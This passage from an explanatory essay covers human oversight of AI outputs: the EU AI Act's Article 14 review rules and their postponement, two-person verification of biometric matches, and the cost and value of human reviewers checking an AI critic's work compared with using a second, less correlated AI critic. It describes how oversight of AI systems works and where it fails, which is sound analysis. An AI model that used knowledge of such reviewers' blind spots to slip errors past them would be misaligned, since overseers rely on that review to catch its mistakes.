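Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, given how little difference warnings and reminders made when Kupfer and colleagues tested them on people choosing job applicants. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a number of reviewers for a given amount of output. A company could presumably meet the requirement with training and a clear interface without knowing whether its reviewers catch 71% of the critic's misses or 39%.

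The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. According to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator.

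The second check adds little if the same strong resemblance misleads both people. Both also start from the AI's proposed match, so their review is advice-first even if neither sees the other's verdict. If each knows that someone else will check, both may look less carefully, as human inspectors did when they followed an accurate colleague.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The EU delayed the article partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality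 management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

These arrangements make sense only if human review is worth paying for, and the expense becomes harder to justify as AI improves. In our example, blind reviewers spend 167 hours, not counting arbitration, to catch between ten and eleven flaws that the critic missed. At $50 an hour, that is about $800 per flaw. If the critic caught 99 of the 100 flaws, the same work would catch fewer than one a day, at nearly $12,000 each. Reviewers would also have more chances to overrule the critic when it was right.

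In fact-checking research, Agarwal and colleagues similarly projected that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of labour between people and AI would barely beat the AI alone. Help from AI also doesn't necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. When Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed participants the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

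Those participants were ordinary online workers answering questions that included graduate-level science, so experts would probably have added more. But GPT-5-mini was much weaker than the best AI of late 2026. For tasks with clear right answers, human reviewers will probably catch fewer and fewer errors that a good AI critic misses.

People may still be worth keeping, even if they make more errors than an AI, because their errors are different. If the company added a second AI critic that also caught 85% of flaws, but whose misses correlated at 0.8 with the first critic's, it would catch only two or three of the 15 flaws the first critic missed. Advised reviewers catch about six. But a critic from another developer with a correlation of only 0.3 would catch about nine, presumably at a fraction of the cost. Companies would have to measure whether people's errors are more independent of the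 first critic's than a different AI's are, and the answer could change with each new model.

Human judgement is harder to replace when the right answer depends on what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences, and that AI can't be expected to predict what they would want in entirely new situations without asking them. This is a good reason to consult people about what counts as a flaw, but not to have them check 10,000 outputs a day against rules they have already agreed on.

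Human review may also serve to make a decision legitimate. Someone the police stop because of a face match may reasonably want a person to be responsible for that decision, even if software would have made fewer mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues endorse a 2024 statement by AI scientists that no AI should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. On this view, the company should employ enough people to understand and answer for the decisions that need a human, even if they then review far fewer outputs. A person who approves an output every minute because a critic found nothing wrong could rarely explain why each output was right.
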